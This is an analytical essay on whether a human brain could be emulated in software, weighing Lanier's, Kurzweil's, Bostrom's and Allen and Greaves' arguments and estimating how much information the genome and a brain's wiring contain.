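# Can the human brain be emulated with self-organising software?

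## What would count as emulating a human brain?

Whole brain emulation, often called "uploading" in popular writing, is a proposed technology for modelling a brain in software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic idea as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has done this for a human brain.

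Fast computers alone are not enough to emulate a human brain. Critics such as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier object that nobody knows how to write the software of a brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replies that nobody has to, because self-organising methods can supply the complexity. Whose argument is stronger depends a good deal on what the software is meant to do, and "emulate" can mean several different goals.

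### Neurons, synapses and networks

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Its branches, the dendrites, collect signals from other cells. If the combined input is strong enough, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, down a fibre called the axon. Stronger input can produce more spikes but not bigger ones. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) put typical baseline rates for human neurons in the cortex and hippocampus at only 0.5 to 4 spikes a second.

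Brains learn through plasticity, lasting changes in the strength or number of synapses. The wiring of an adult brain therefore partly reflects the person's experiences. A connectome is a map of that wiring that shows which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, with about 69 billion in the cerebellum, which has only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. The total is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that a sample this small only narrows the male average to between 73 and 99 billion. A second team used the same counting method on the brains of five elderly women, and its results imply an average of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation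 for the difference. Roberto Lent, whose group made the second count, has since defended the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), citing the difficulty of post-mortem work on human brains, though he too recommends caution with such estimates.

Synapses are harder to count. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. They regard the estimate for the neocortex (the bulk of the cortex) as the most precise available, at 164 trillion give or take 17%, which if correct rules out the bottom of that range. AI Impacts estimates 180 to 320 trillion in *Scale of the Human Brain*. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, found published figures ranging from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. For 86 billion neurons, that gives a total of 43 to 1,300 trillion, with each synapse counted once and not at both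 ends. But the figure of 30,000 rests on a sample of 158 neurons from the cortex, and four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, so it is a poor guide to the whole brain. A few hundred trillion seems the safest working number.

Artificial neural networks are described in terms borrowed from neuroscience, but they share little of the brain's biology. An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The weights are the network's main parameters, the adjustable values that determine what it does. They are set by training rather than chosen one by one by a programmer. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* describes how this works for language models such as ChatGPT. The weights start out random, the network predicts the next word of a text,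 and an algorithm changes the weights when the prediction is wrong. The standard algorithm is backpropagation, which sends the error backwards through the network to compute how each weight should change.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom take the word "emulation" from computer science, where a program can stand in for another machine by reproducing its low-level functions. They distinguish emulation, which mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce a system's outward results, from simulation, which mimics the results themselves.

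They also give a stricter version. Treat the brain as a system whose state x changes from moment to moment by a rule f, under inputs I, and whose outputs O depend on the state by a second rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has a state and two rules of its own, F and G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if F is the same as the brain's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Two models could therefore give the same outputs for the same inputs even though only one of them is an emulation.

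Requiring a copy to behave exactly like the original is too strict for any brain. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until the copy and the original diverge, and even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard: the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise the brain already tolerates. The copy would then do something the original might have done.

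Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction but specify that an emulation implements the same internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Someone who emulates an old computer, for example, reproduces its processor and memory but ignores the voltages in its circuits, because the voltages make no difference to the computation beyond the bits they encode. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains have a similar cut-off, a scale below which the details stop mattering to what happens above, and they call this property scale separation. Physicists can predict a laser's large-scale behaviour without following each atom because lasers have scale separation, but turbulent fluids lack it. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains lacked it too. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants placed the cut-off somewhere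 between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of chemicals inside each part of each cell. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of biological detail as an unresolved question.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that people could emulate a brain without understanding intelligence, which makes the idea attractive to anyone worried about writing the software. The builders would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. They would not need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, only how it responds to a signal. This approach requires less theory but a very large amount of measurement. Sandberg and Bostrom say some functional understanding is still necessary to know which data are relevant and to test the result.

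Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of model with the example of a language model trained on everything one person wrote in a diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, as long as the prompts resemble the diary. If prompted about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely generate something plausible but made up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory from the stored trace, or report that there was none. They explain that a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the internal state of the writer's brain, so a great many different brains could have produced the same pages.

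The argument is good, but it slightly overstates the contrast. People also confabulate, and a faithful emulation of a person who misremembers her childhood should misremember it in the same way. An emulation should therefore be judged by whether its answers, true or false, come from the process that would have produced them in her, not by whether it is honest about gaps.

Outside these definitions, the terms are used loosely. Neuroscientists call almost any computer run of a neural model a simulation, as in the phrase "large-scale simulation". Schons, who led the 2025 project, told the Allen Institute in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that language models are in a sense brain simulators. But in an essay for Asimov Press, *Building Brains on a Computer*, he says they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's, much as an aeroplane's differs from a bird's.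 The first statement fits his own team's definition, under which a simulation only has to match the outputs. The difference in architecture only stops language models from counting as emulations.

### The minimal brain emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues make the distinction checkable by grading models on seven dimensions and naming the level at which a model begins to qualify as an emulation. Their terms include "compartment model", which divides a neuron into segments that each have their own electrical state, whereas a simpler "point neuron" model treats the cell as a single spot. They also refer to neuromodulators, which are chemicals, such as dopamine, that alter how neurons respond.

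| Dimension | Pure simulation | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Coverage | A small circuit, much less than one brain area | Roughly the whole body's neurons |
| Cell types | One | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuron model | Unspecified | Compartments |
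| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or finer |

A model that meets this standard is only a candidate. Zanichelli and colleagues separately consider its faithfulness, meaning how closely its predictions match a real brain. They also grade its outputs on separate scales: how complex the behaviour is, how much of a personality it shows, whether it holds up in unfamiliar situations, and how long the model keeps learning, from seconds to years.

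The table's criteria are a proposal by experts, and they are slightly at odds with the definition of emulation. If an emulation may choose its level of detail, a network of point neurons that reproduced the dynamics exactly at that level would meet the definition but fail the criteria. The criteria also vary between sources. Schons's guide, published a month after the report, lists milliseconds where the table lists microseconds, and it adds a virtual body. In his Asimov Press essay, he gives a shorter list, acknowledges that no official one exists, and writes that no existing model contains everything even on the shorter list.

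Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it has at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it represents. This is easy to verify for a fly. For a human, the standard count puts the threshold at 77 billion neurons, but Goriely's plausible range for the average count is 61 to 99 billion. Researchers would therefore have to count the neurons in a particular human brain to know whether a model of it qualified.

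### Three different targets

Sandberg and Bostrom rank possible achievements on a ladder, and two of its rungs are easy to run together. A "species generic" emulation produces the full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of a human being. It has to work as a human brain works, but it need not be anybody. An "individual" emulation must be more like one particular brain than like any other, and must keep most of that brain's memories and skills. (Higher rungs concern consciousness and personal identity, which Sandberg and Bostrom leave mostly aside.)

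A third target is a machine that performs as well as people do. This requires no emulation, because a machine could match the brain's capabilities without sharing any of its internal workings. Carlsmith (2020) is concerned with this target in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which treats the brain as evidence about how much computing is enough for those capabilities.

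An argument can succeed for one of these targets and fail for another. The diary example is a strong argument against recovering a particular person from what she wrote, because her writing lacks the necessary information. It has little force against emulating a generic human brain, which doesn't need any particular person's childhood memories, and almost none against reaching human-level performance. Schons thinks language models already surpass humans on many cognitive tasks, which is evidence about performance but almost no evidence about whether anyone could copy a brain.

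Whether learning can substitute for programming also depends on whether the goal is to emulate a particular person. An emulated brain of no particular person might start out immature, as infants do, and acquire its detailed structure from experience, so nobody would have to specify hundreds of trillions of synapses in advance. This wouldn't work for a specific person, because her memories come from her particular history, and the same general rules of growth and learning would produce someone else if given a different history. The details have to come from measuring her. Emulating an individual may also require a more detailed model. Some participants in the 2007 workshop thought it would take a model of the electrical state of each cell's membrane, which is a level below a plain network of spiking neurons.

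In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil moves between two goals, emulating the full functionality of the human brain and reaching human-level intelligence in a machine. He adds that reverse engineering the brain is not the only route to strong AI. These claims are consistent, but evidence that strong AI can be reached by another route is not necessarily evidence that the brain can be emulated.

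### What "self-organising" means

The methods Kurzweil has in mind are neural nets, Markov models and genetic algorithms. Neural nets learn their weights from examples. A Markov model represents a sequence, such as the sounds of speech, by the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which engineers usually estimate from data. A genetic algorithm generates many candidate solutions, keeps the ones that score best, and varies and recombines them over many generations. In all three, a person writes a fairly short procedure, and running it produces the detail. Kurzweil says that such methods, "when set up in the right way", can behave in complex ways that their designers could not have predicted, and he denies that they are an easy short cut.

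In a broad sense, self-organisation covers any procedure in which the detailed structure comes from learning, evolution or growth rather than from a programmer. That includes networks that learn by backpropagation, and so nearly all of modern machine learning.

A stricter sense of "self-organising" is closer to what biologists mean when they say that a brain organises itself. Each part changes only in response to local signals, and no central process computes an error and distributes corrections. A synapse that strengthens whenever the neurons on its two sides fire in close succession meets this condition. Backpropagation does not, because the correction to each weight depends on an error measured at the network's output. Genetic algorithms also fail it, because something has to score every candidate and decide which survive. Kurzweil's examples, at least as engineers ordinarily run them,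 are self-organising only in the broad sense.

The broad sense is enough if the goal is human-level performance, because it does not matter how the machine got its structure. The strict sense is needed for the claim that software could build itself as a brain does. A network that learned by backpropagation would be poor evidence for that claim, however capable it became.

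## Why might fast hardware not be enough, and what is the self-organisation reply?

Kurzweil's remarks about self-organising methods come from a 2001 reply to Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who had attacked the idea that ever faster computers would lead to machines as intelligent as people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a related case for brain-like learning in 1998, and Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves renewed Lanier's objection in 2011. All of them accept that a fast computer with the wrong software would not think, but they disagree about where the right software could come from and how much people would have to understand to get it.

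### Lanier's objection

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) describes Moore's law as a doubling of computing speed for a given cost about every year and a half. At that rate, a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. He doesn't dispute the trend, but he complains that programmers do not write much better software as computers get faster, and he gives four main reasons.

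Software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", so a small mistake can stop a whole program.

Overheads grow faster than the problem, so doubling a problem's size usually makes it take much more than twice as long to solve. Lanier's laptop once took an hour to index his files. Ten years later, a far faster laptop needed all night, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a computer a million times faster can handle a problem only a thousand times larger in the same time. If the work doubles with every added item, that computer can handle only about twenty more items.

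As a program grows, more of it consists of old code written at different times for different purposes, and programmers spend more effort on the incompatibilities between the pieces.

Finally, Lanier argues that layers that change fast cannot change very much. Operating systems change slowly, while the applications that run on them change quickly but stay within narrow limits. He sees the same pattern in biology, where germs soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He uses this point to argue against self-organisation. Some of his colleagues imagined a neural network, running on Linux, that would grow until it had a moment of insight and rewrote the operating system underneath it.

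He is equally doubtful about evolving software. More than a decade of research on Darwinian methods had produced some impressive isolated results but had not made software better in general. He argues that evolution refines designs well but easily gets stuck on one that no small change would improve, even when a very different design would be better.

His argument can be set out as follows:

1. A machine with human abilities needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
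2. Either people write that software, or it develops by itself through growth or evolution.
3. People have given no evidence that they can write it, and their usual methods work worse as programs get larger.
4. Software that changes by itself changes slowly or within narrow limits.
5. Therefore, faster hardware alone will not produce the machine.

Lanier sees no evidence that Moore's law can overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", which leaves open the possibility of such achievements. He does not claim to know whether software is unwieldy by nature or only because of human error, but he says this is the most important question about the future of mankind if forecasts of superintelligent machines have any credibility. He offers only "metaphorical support" for the view that the difficulty is intrinsic.

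The point about overheads applies poorly to brains, because the work of running a neural network model grows roughly in proportion to the number of synapses, which is large but fixed in a human brain. Lanier's warning could still apply to the separate problem of finding the right settings for all those synapses.

A more obvious difficulty with the point about layers is that people learn. A child's genome stays practically the same for life, yet the child can learn to speak, read and do calculus, so a fast layer can change a great deal on top of a fixed one. Similarly, a network running on Linux can learn without rewriting Linux. But a weaker form of Lanier's point still has some force, because whatever stays fixed in a learner limits what it can learn, and somebody has to choose a suitable architecture and learning rule.

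### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, agrees that sufficient hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He therefore accepts Lanier's conclusion. What he rejects is the assumption that people must either write the software from scratch or wait for it to evolve, because engineers can also study a working example, the human brain. He complains that Lanier never mentions this, although it is his main thesis about the software of intelligence. His own argument is roughly this:

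1. The human brain already uses the methods of human intelligence.
2. Researchers can work out those methods region by region, and within thirty years will have detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions.
3. Many of the methods are self-organising, so engineers only have to specify the methods and not all the detail that results.
4. Computers can run these methods.
5. Therefore, the software will be available by around 2030, about ten years after $1,000 buys enough hardware.

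Self-organisation appears only in step 3 and does not replace step 2. Kurzweil says that nobody will program human intelligence link by link, but he also denies that a huge genetic algorithm would evolve it, and agrees with Lanier that such a search would get stuck. His caveat that self-organising methods are no "easy short cut" is important, because people would still have to model hundreds of regions, each organised differently, and then let learning fill in the rest. "Nobody has to write it" is therefore too strong a summary of his position.

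He claims that self-organisation adds complexity without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. This is plausible for one kind of brittleness. One wrong instruction in a rule-based program can make every later step wrong. A neural network's output usually depends on many weights added together, so a small error in one tends to make little difference. The programmer also does not have to foresee every case or keep thousands of rules consistent. But the network still runs on ordinary software and stops if that software crashes.

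Allen and Greaves later used an example of a different kind of brittleness. A commenter in the online discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* recalls that they wanted an AI that could infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. A network could work almost as well after a few of its weights were damaged and still fail to make this inference. Tolerance of internal faults is separate from competence in unfamiliar situations, and Kurzweil's argument supports only the first. Only testing can show whether trained networks have the second.

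Kurzweil's best evidence for step 2 is the work of Lloyd Watts, who built software models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. According to Kurzweil, the software matched the results of subtle experiments on human hearing, and it helped a speech recogniser pick out one speaker against background noise. This shows that modelling brain regions can produce useful software. But the regions Watts modelled are a small share of several hundred, and hearing is a favourable case because experimenters can control the input exactly. It is much less clear what they would feed into a region involved in planning, or what output they should expect.

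Kurzweil also accuses Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a whole field by the difficulties of one's current work. In the mid-1980s, he says, biochemists who had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. Yet if they had started at that rate and doubled their speed every year, they would have finished in under fourteen. The comparison is weaker than it looks because sequencing repeats much the same operation on similar material, whereas Kurzweil himself stresses that brain regions differ in their cells, signalling and connections. A good model of one region might help only a little with modelling the next.

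Some of Kurzweil's figures support Lanier. He estimates that software development productivity doubles every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubles about every year. Over thirty years, programmers would become 32 times more productive, while processors would deliver about a billion times more performance for the same price. If people had to write a brain's software by hand, they would fall further behind the hardware. Kurzweil's position therefore depends heavily on learning from the brain and letting the software organise itself.

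Kurzweil returned to the dispute in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which he later said he had written to answer his critics, including those who thought software was "stuck in the mud" (quoted in *Kurzweil Responds*, 2011). In the book, he adds evidence that algorithms improve, as chips do. Between 1945 and 1985, for instance, researchers cut the number of operations needed to solve one representative equation by a factor of 300,000. This is a fair answer to Lanier's point about overheads, at least for problems of that sort. But the researchers knew what counted as a correct solution, and nobody has an equally clear specification for a mind.

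The book also moves Kurzweil's forecast forward. In 2001 he expected detailed models of all the brain's regions by 2031, but in 2005 he expected them by 2025. The 2025 deadline passed without models that are detailed in any demanding sense, as the survey of the field that Schons led that year shows. The 2031 deadline is still a few years away.

### Bostrom's three ingredients

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, contrasts two approaches. One is Cyc, a knowledge base that a team had spent over a decade filling by hand with facts and rules of thumb. The other is to build a machine that learns as a child does. He argues that, besides hardware, people would have to supply this brain-like machine with suitable learning rules, an adequate initial architecture and plenty of sensory input.

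Bostrom thinks sensory input is easy to provide with cameras, microphones and robot limbs. He also suspects that the brain uses very few learning rules, "maybe as few as two or three". One candidate is Hebbian learning, which strengthens synapses between cells that are active together and is self-organising in the strict sense. He admits that nobody had explained how it could account for all human learning, including the storage of structured knowledge in long-term memory.

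He had little hope for backpropagation, which he described as biologically unrealistic and suitable only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. He was wrong about the size limit, since engineers now use backpropagation to train far larger networks. But his doubts about its biological realism are still relevant to anyone who wants software that organises itself as a brain does.

The initial architecture is what worries him most. A newborn's brain is not a blank slate, and he accepts that programmers might have to write a considerable amount of its structure by hand. The approach would turn out to be unexpectedly difficult if every mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit. He gives several reasons to doubt this:

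- When researchers redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that part of the cortex developed sensitivity to visual features.
- Braille readers who have been blind since early childhood can recruit their visual cortex for touch.
- Other parts of the cortex can often take over the work of a damaged area if the damage happens early in life.
- The neocortex has a similar layout across its different regions and even across species.
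- Human intelligence evolved over a relatively short period, which left little time for evolution to add a lot of specialised circuitry.

The ferret experiment is good evidence that the senses do not each need a completely separate design. It is weaker evidence that the brain needs little inborn structure, because the rewired tissue was still cortex, growing in a ferret that had inherited everything else a ferret brain needs. Bostrom points out that some older regions are irreplaceable, such as the hippocampus, without which people can no longer learn new facts or form memories of new events. The evidence therefore supports a flexible neocortex more strongly than a simple starting program for the whole brain, and it doesn't show how much that program must contain.

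Bostrom's "wild guess" was that by 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to use them. He did not mean a complete understanding of the brain or a biologically realistic model of it, so his aim was to match human performance rather than to emulate anyone. By 2012 there was still no agreed account of how the brain learns. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had only meant to outline one side of the case, and he put the probability of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) by 2033 at less than 50%.

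### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Allen and Greaves argued in *Technology Review* that the "singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, was not near. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that reprints passages from both sides, quotes their main claim about software: creating it "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". In their view, researchers had barely begun to acquire that understanding.

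AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs the argument around three routes: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves considered each unlikely to succeed by 2045. They doubted duplication because, even with a very good scan, modellers would still need to know how the scanned parts behave. They doubted that people could build an equivalent by then because AI research was far from the goal and did not seem to be speeding up.

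Allen and Greaves use the term "complexity brake" for the tendency of each discovery to reveal further complications. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more neural variation they find, so that understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more". This could well be true without supporting their date, because progress depends on how fast tools and methods improve as well as on how difficult the next step is. AI Impacts similarly argues that slow progress towards a distant goal does not show that researchers will miss a particular deadline. To support their date, Allen and Greaves would have needed some measure of both how far researchers still had to go and how fast they were progressing.

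According to Scientific American's *Modular complexity and reverse engineering the brain*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch considered how quickly the possible interactions in a system multiply as it gains components. He calculated that working through the interactions among the 2 million neurons he assigned to the visual cortex would take around 10 million years, even allowing for Moore's law.

This calculation covers all possible interactions, however, and a brain contains only a tiny fraction of them. Published figures range from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron, so 2 million neurons would have between 2 and 60 billion synapses. Mapping them would be a huge job, but it would take far less than 10 million years. Koch's own reply to the pessimistic conclusion is that biological systems are modular. If groups of components interact mostly among themselves, researchers can study one group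 at a time.

Kurzweil answered Allen and Greaves within days. According to *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, he understood them to claim that every structure and neural circuit is unique. He called this "simply impossible", because that design would need hundreds of trillions of bytes and the genome holds far less. He attributed the brain's trillions of connections to repetition. He said the cortex has about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms, and the cerebellum repeats its own patterns billions of times. He accepted that experience adds a lot of information to a brain, but replied that it can do the same for an AI system.

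The self-organisation reply is reasonable if the goal is a working human brain that isn't a copy of any particular person's. It does not help much with copying an individual, because a simple original design does not reduce the number of synapses researchers have to measure. Repetition also does not explain how the repeated circuit works, although it means researchers may only have to work that out once.

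Kurzweil also protested that he had never proposed to simulate a whole brain "bottom up" without understanding its functions. He wanted to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and to use the results to guide AI. So he and Allen agree that this route requires people to understand the brain, and differ mainly over how quickly they can do it. Kurzweil has the same disagreement with Lanier, whose *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) denies that fundamental intellectual achievement is inexorably speeding up.

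### Writing, training and copying

Lanier and Kurzweil are often talking about different kinds of software. Lanier's examples are mostly programs that people wrote instruction by instruction, such as operating systems, file indexers and word processors. He concedes in passing that speech recognition and language translation have improved. Speech recognition is one of Kurzweil's favourite examples, and engineers build it by training models on recordings instead of writing every rule for turning sounds into words. Lanier's evidence that people are bad at writing large programs is therefore weak evidence of how far they can get by training them.

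A letter in Commentary describes a group at Google that built programs to translate between English and Arabic by applying self-organising methods to large collections of matching texts, although nobody in the group spoke Arabic. They could build a system that used the rules of Arabic grammar without knowing those rules themselves, but they needed a training procedure and many examples of correct translations. Training changes what people have to write and know, but does not remove the need for either. To emulate a brain, somebody would still have to decide what the network should learn from, what counts as success and what structure it should begin with.

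Allen and Greaves sometimes seem to leave too little room for the possibility that building an equivalent of the brain from scratch could include training one. If it can, people might reach human-level performance without first explaining human cognition. Their claim that the software requires such an explanation would then be false, even if they were right about how slowly neuroscience advances.

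Another approach is to copy the brain. Cannon (2011) argues in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that a sufficiently detailed scan would let people run a brain that nobody understood. Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis about whole brain emulation is a more careful version of this idea, since they allow that some functional understanding is necessary. But as Allen and Greaves pointed out, a map of a brain's structure doesn't specify how its parts change over time. Cannon replies that scans of function will improve too, and mentions functional magnetic resonance imaging. This is a poor example, because the technique tracks changes in blood flow across patches of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons, so it cannot show what an individual synapse does.

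His broader point still holds, because someone copying a brain might only need to know how each part behaves, not why a whole circuit produces a thought. People in this debate use "understanding" for both kinds of knowledge, so one side can easily show that understanding is necessary and the other that it isn't.

### What each side should expect to see

The positions lead to different expectations, some with dates attached.

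| Position | Expected if it is right | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lanier: software holds machines back | Hardware keeps improving, but software remains unreliable and dependent on people | Software that carries out complex engineering largely by itself |
| Kurzweil: the brain is the source of the methods | Detailed models of several hundred brain regions by 2031, and software with human abilities by around 2030 | Few such models by then, or human-level software that owes little to them |
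| Bostrom: a few learning rules and experience do most of the work | A modest starting structure is enough for a network to learn many different abilities | Each ability turns out to need its own elaborate inborn circuit |
| Allen and Greaves: complexity slows research down | No human-level AI by 2045, and a brain that gets harder to understand with each advance | Human-level AI before 2045, by any route |
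| Cannon: scanning can replace understanding | An accurate scan runs properly before anyone can explain how it works | Accurate maps that fail until researchers work out how the parts behave |

Lanier's prediction is the hardest to test because he gives no sharp threshold. He jokes that if Moore's law holds, we will have "a planet of helpdesks" within twenty or thirty years, with almost everyone spending their time maintaining computers. More seriously, he claims that computers will not become "semi-autonomous, superintelligent, virtuoso engineers" if the next half-century of software resembles the last. A program that could design, test and repair large systems with little help would contradict his view, but an unreliable one that needed some supervision would not.

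Human-level AI could also arrive around 2030 and confirm Kurzweil's timetable without supporting his argument about the brain. It would support that argument only if people had built it using methods they learned from brains. If they had mostly trained large networks by backpropagation, its arrival would be strong evidence against Lanier and against Allen and Greaves's deadline, but not against the complexity brake as a claim about neuroscience.

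## How much information must the program start with?

Kurzweil's reply to Lanier works only if people can specify a brain's methods without specifying all the detail those methods produce. That would help little if the methods themselves took trillions of lines of code. Kurzweil thinks they must take far fewer, because every human brain grows from a genome, and the genome is small.

### Kurzweil's estimate

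In his 2001 reply for Edge, Kurzweil started with the human genome, which takes 800 million bytes to write out. Much of it is repetitive, and one sequence, Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. He estimated that removing the redundancy would leave only 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word took up. The finished brain contains far more information than the genome. He explained the difference by saying that the brain's wiring starts out partly random and then organises itself as the person encounters the world.

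Kurzweil's figures had shifted a little by August 2010, when Ganapati reported them for Wired in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*. He now compressed the genome to 50 million bytes and assigned half of that to the brain, which gave 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. Terry Sejnowski, head of a computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that this might be enough to simulate a human brain. Kurzweil added that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until people trained it, so his million lines describe something closer to a newborn than to an adult.

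His starting figure is easy to check. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each holds 2 bits of information because it can take one of four forms. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 million bytes.

The sixteenfold compression is more doubtful. Copies of Alu have mutated separately, so lossless compression has to record their differences. Much of the genome may have no function, and a programmer could leave that part out, but doing so would rely on a judgement about biology and would not be lossless. Assigning half of the total to the brain is also a guess, since many genes are active both in the brain and elsewhere. Still, Kurzweil's argument doesn't need either step, because even the uncompressed genome contains far less information than a full description of the brain's wiring.

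### The size of a wiring list

Suppose someone wrote down the wiring of a human brain as a list that names, for each neuron, the partner at every one of its outgoing synapses. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits. For 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) synapses, the list would need:

10¹⁴ × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 450 terabytes

450 terabytes ÷ 775 megabytes ≈ 600,000

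The list would therefore be about 600,000 times the size of the genome. If the brain has a few hundred trillion synapses, which seems more likely, the ratio is over a million. Recording synapse strengths would add a few bits per synapse.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". Using rounder numbers, he estimates in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) that the genome falls short by at least six orders of magnitude. His figures give slightly less than six, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

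Small animals have no such bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a complete table of their connections would take about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, so the genome could in principle specify every connection. The human genome could not do this for the cortex, whose wiring alone would take about 260 terabytes by their estimate.

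The human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain. Zador gives two examples of how much a short rule can produce. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size, though not an interesting one. "Given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible" is almost as short and produces a very capable network, but following it takes an enormous amount of computing, while the grid rule takes hardly any.

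### Why a short program can have a long output

The Kolmogorov complexity, or algorithmic complexity, of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints a description of it and then stops. The first trillion digits of pi look random, but their Kolmogorov complexity is very low because a few lines of code can print them. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

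The choice of programming language changes the answer by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to another. No method can find the shortest program for every object. But the length of any program that prints the object is an upper limit on its complexity, which makes the idea useful here.

If K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, an upper limit for a particular brain looks like this:

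K(brain) ≤ genome + decoder + experience + chance + c

Each term is a length in bits. The decoder is whatever turns a genome into a body, including the chemistry of the fertilised egg. Experience covers every outside signal that affected the brain's wiring, and chance covers every random event in the brain's growth that had a lasting effect. The constant c is the small number of bits needed to combine the pieces.

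Kurzweil's estimate covers only the genome. His dispute with his critics is mostly about how much the other terms matter.

### The genome needs a cell and a world

The biologist PZ Myers attacked the estimate as soon as he read the Wired report. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he wrote, "The genome is not the program; it's the data." He sees the program as the organism's development, in which genes, cells and their surroundings continually affect one another. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he says Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists could not learn from those bytes that RHEB activates one protein complex and inhibits another; they had to discover it by experiment. Myers argues that a simulation grown from the genome would have to get such interactions right for all the proteins involved.

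Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to reverse engineer the brain from its genome. He had used the genome in one of several arguments against the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He claimed only that the genome limits the amount of information in a brain before the brain interacts with its environment.

Myers rejected this in a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He argued that measuring the information in a seed puts no upper limit on the complexity of the process it starts. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel processor does not show how little information it takes to create all the software that runs on it, and that building a perfect emulator of the processor does not also produce the video game *Halo*.

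The comparison works well for an adult brain, because software reaches a processor from outside, much as languages and memories reach a brain. Kurzweil had already said that his simulation would need training. The comparison works less well for growth. If proteins interact by fixed laws, their interactions can produce intricate results without adding algorithmic complexity, just as a program for pi can print more and more digits without getting longer. Myers is right that development adds information, but any added algorithmic information has to come from the decoder, the outside world or chance, rather than from the interactions alone.

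His point about the decoder is stronger. A cell reads the genome using chemistry that a programmer would have to supply in some form. In principle, the laws of physics and a description of a fertilised egg would be enough, and an egg probably does not contain anything like 450 terabytes of wiring instructions. But simulating a growing brain molecule by molecule is far beyond any computer. A practical program would have to replace most of the chemistry with simpler rules about cells, and the size of the genome does not limit how long those rules would be. "A million lines of code" is best read as the size of a data file, and the programmer would also have to write the program that reads it.

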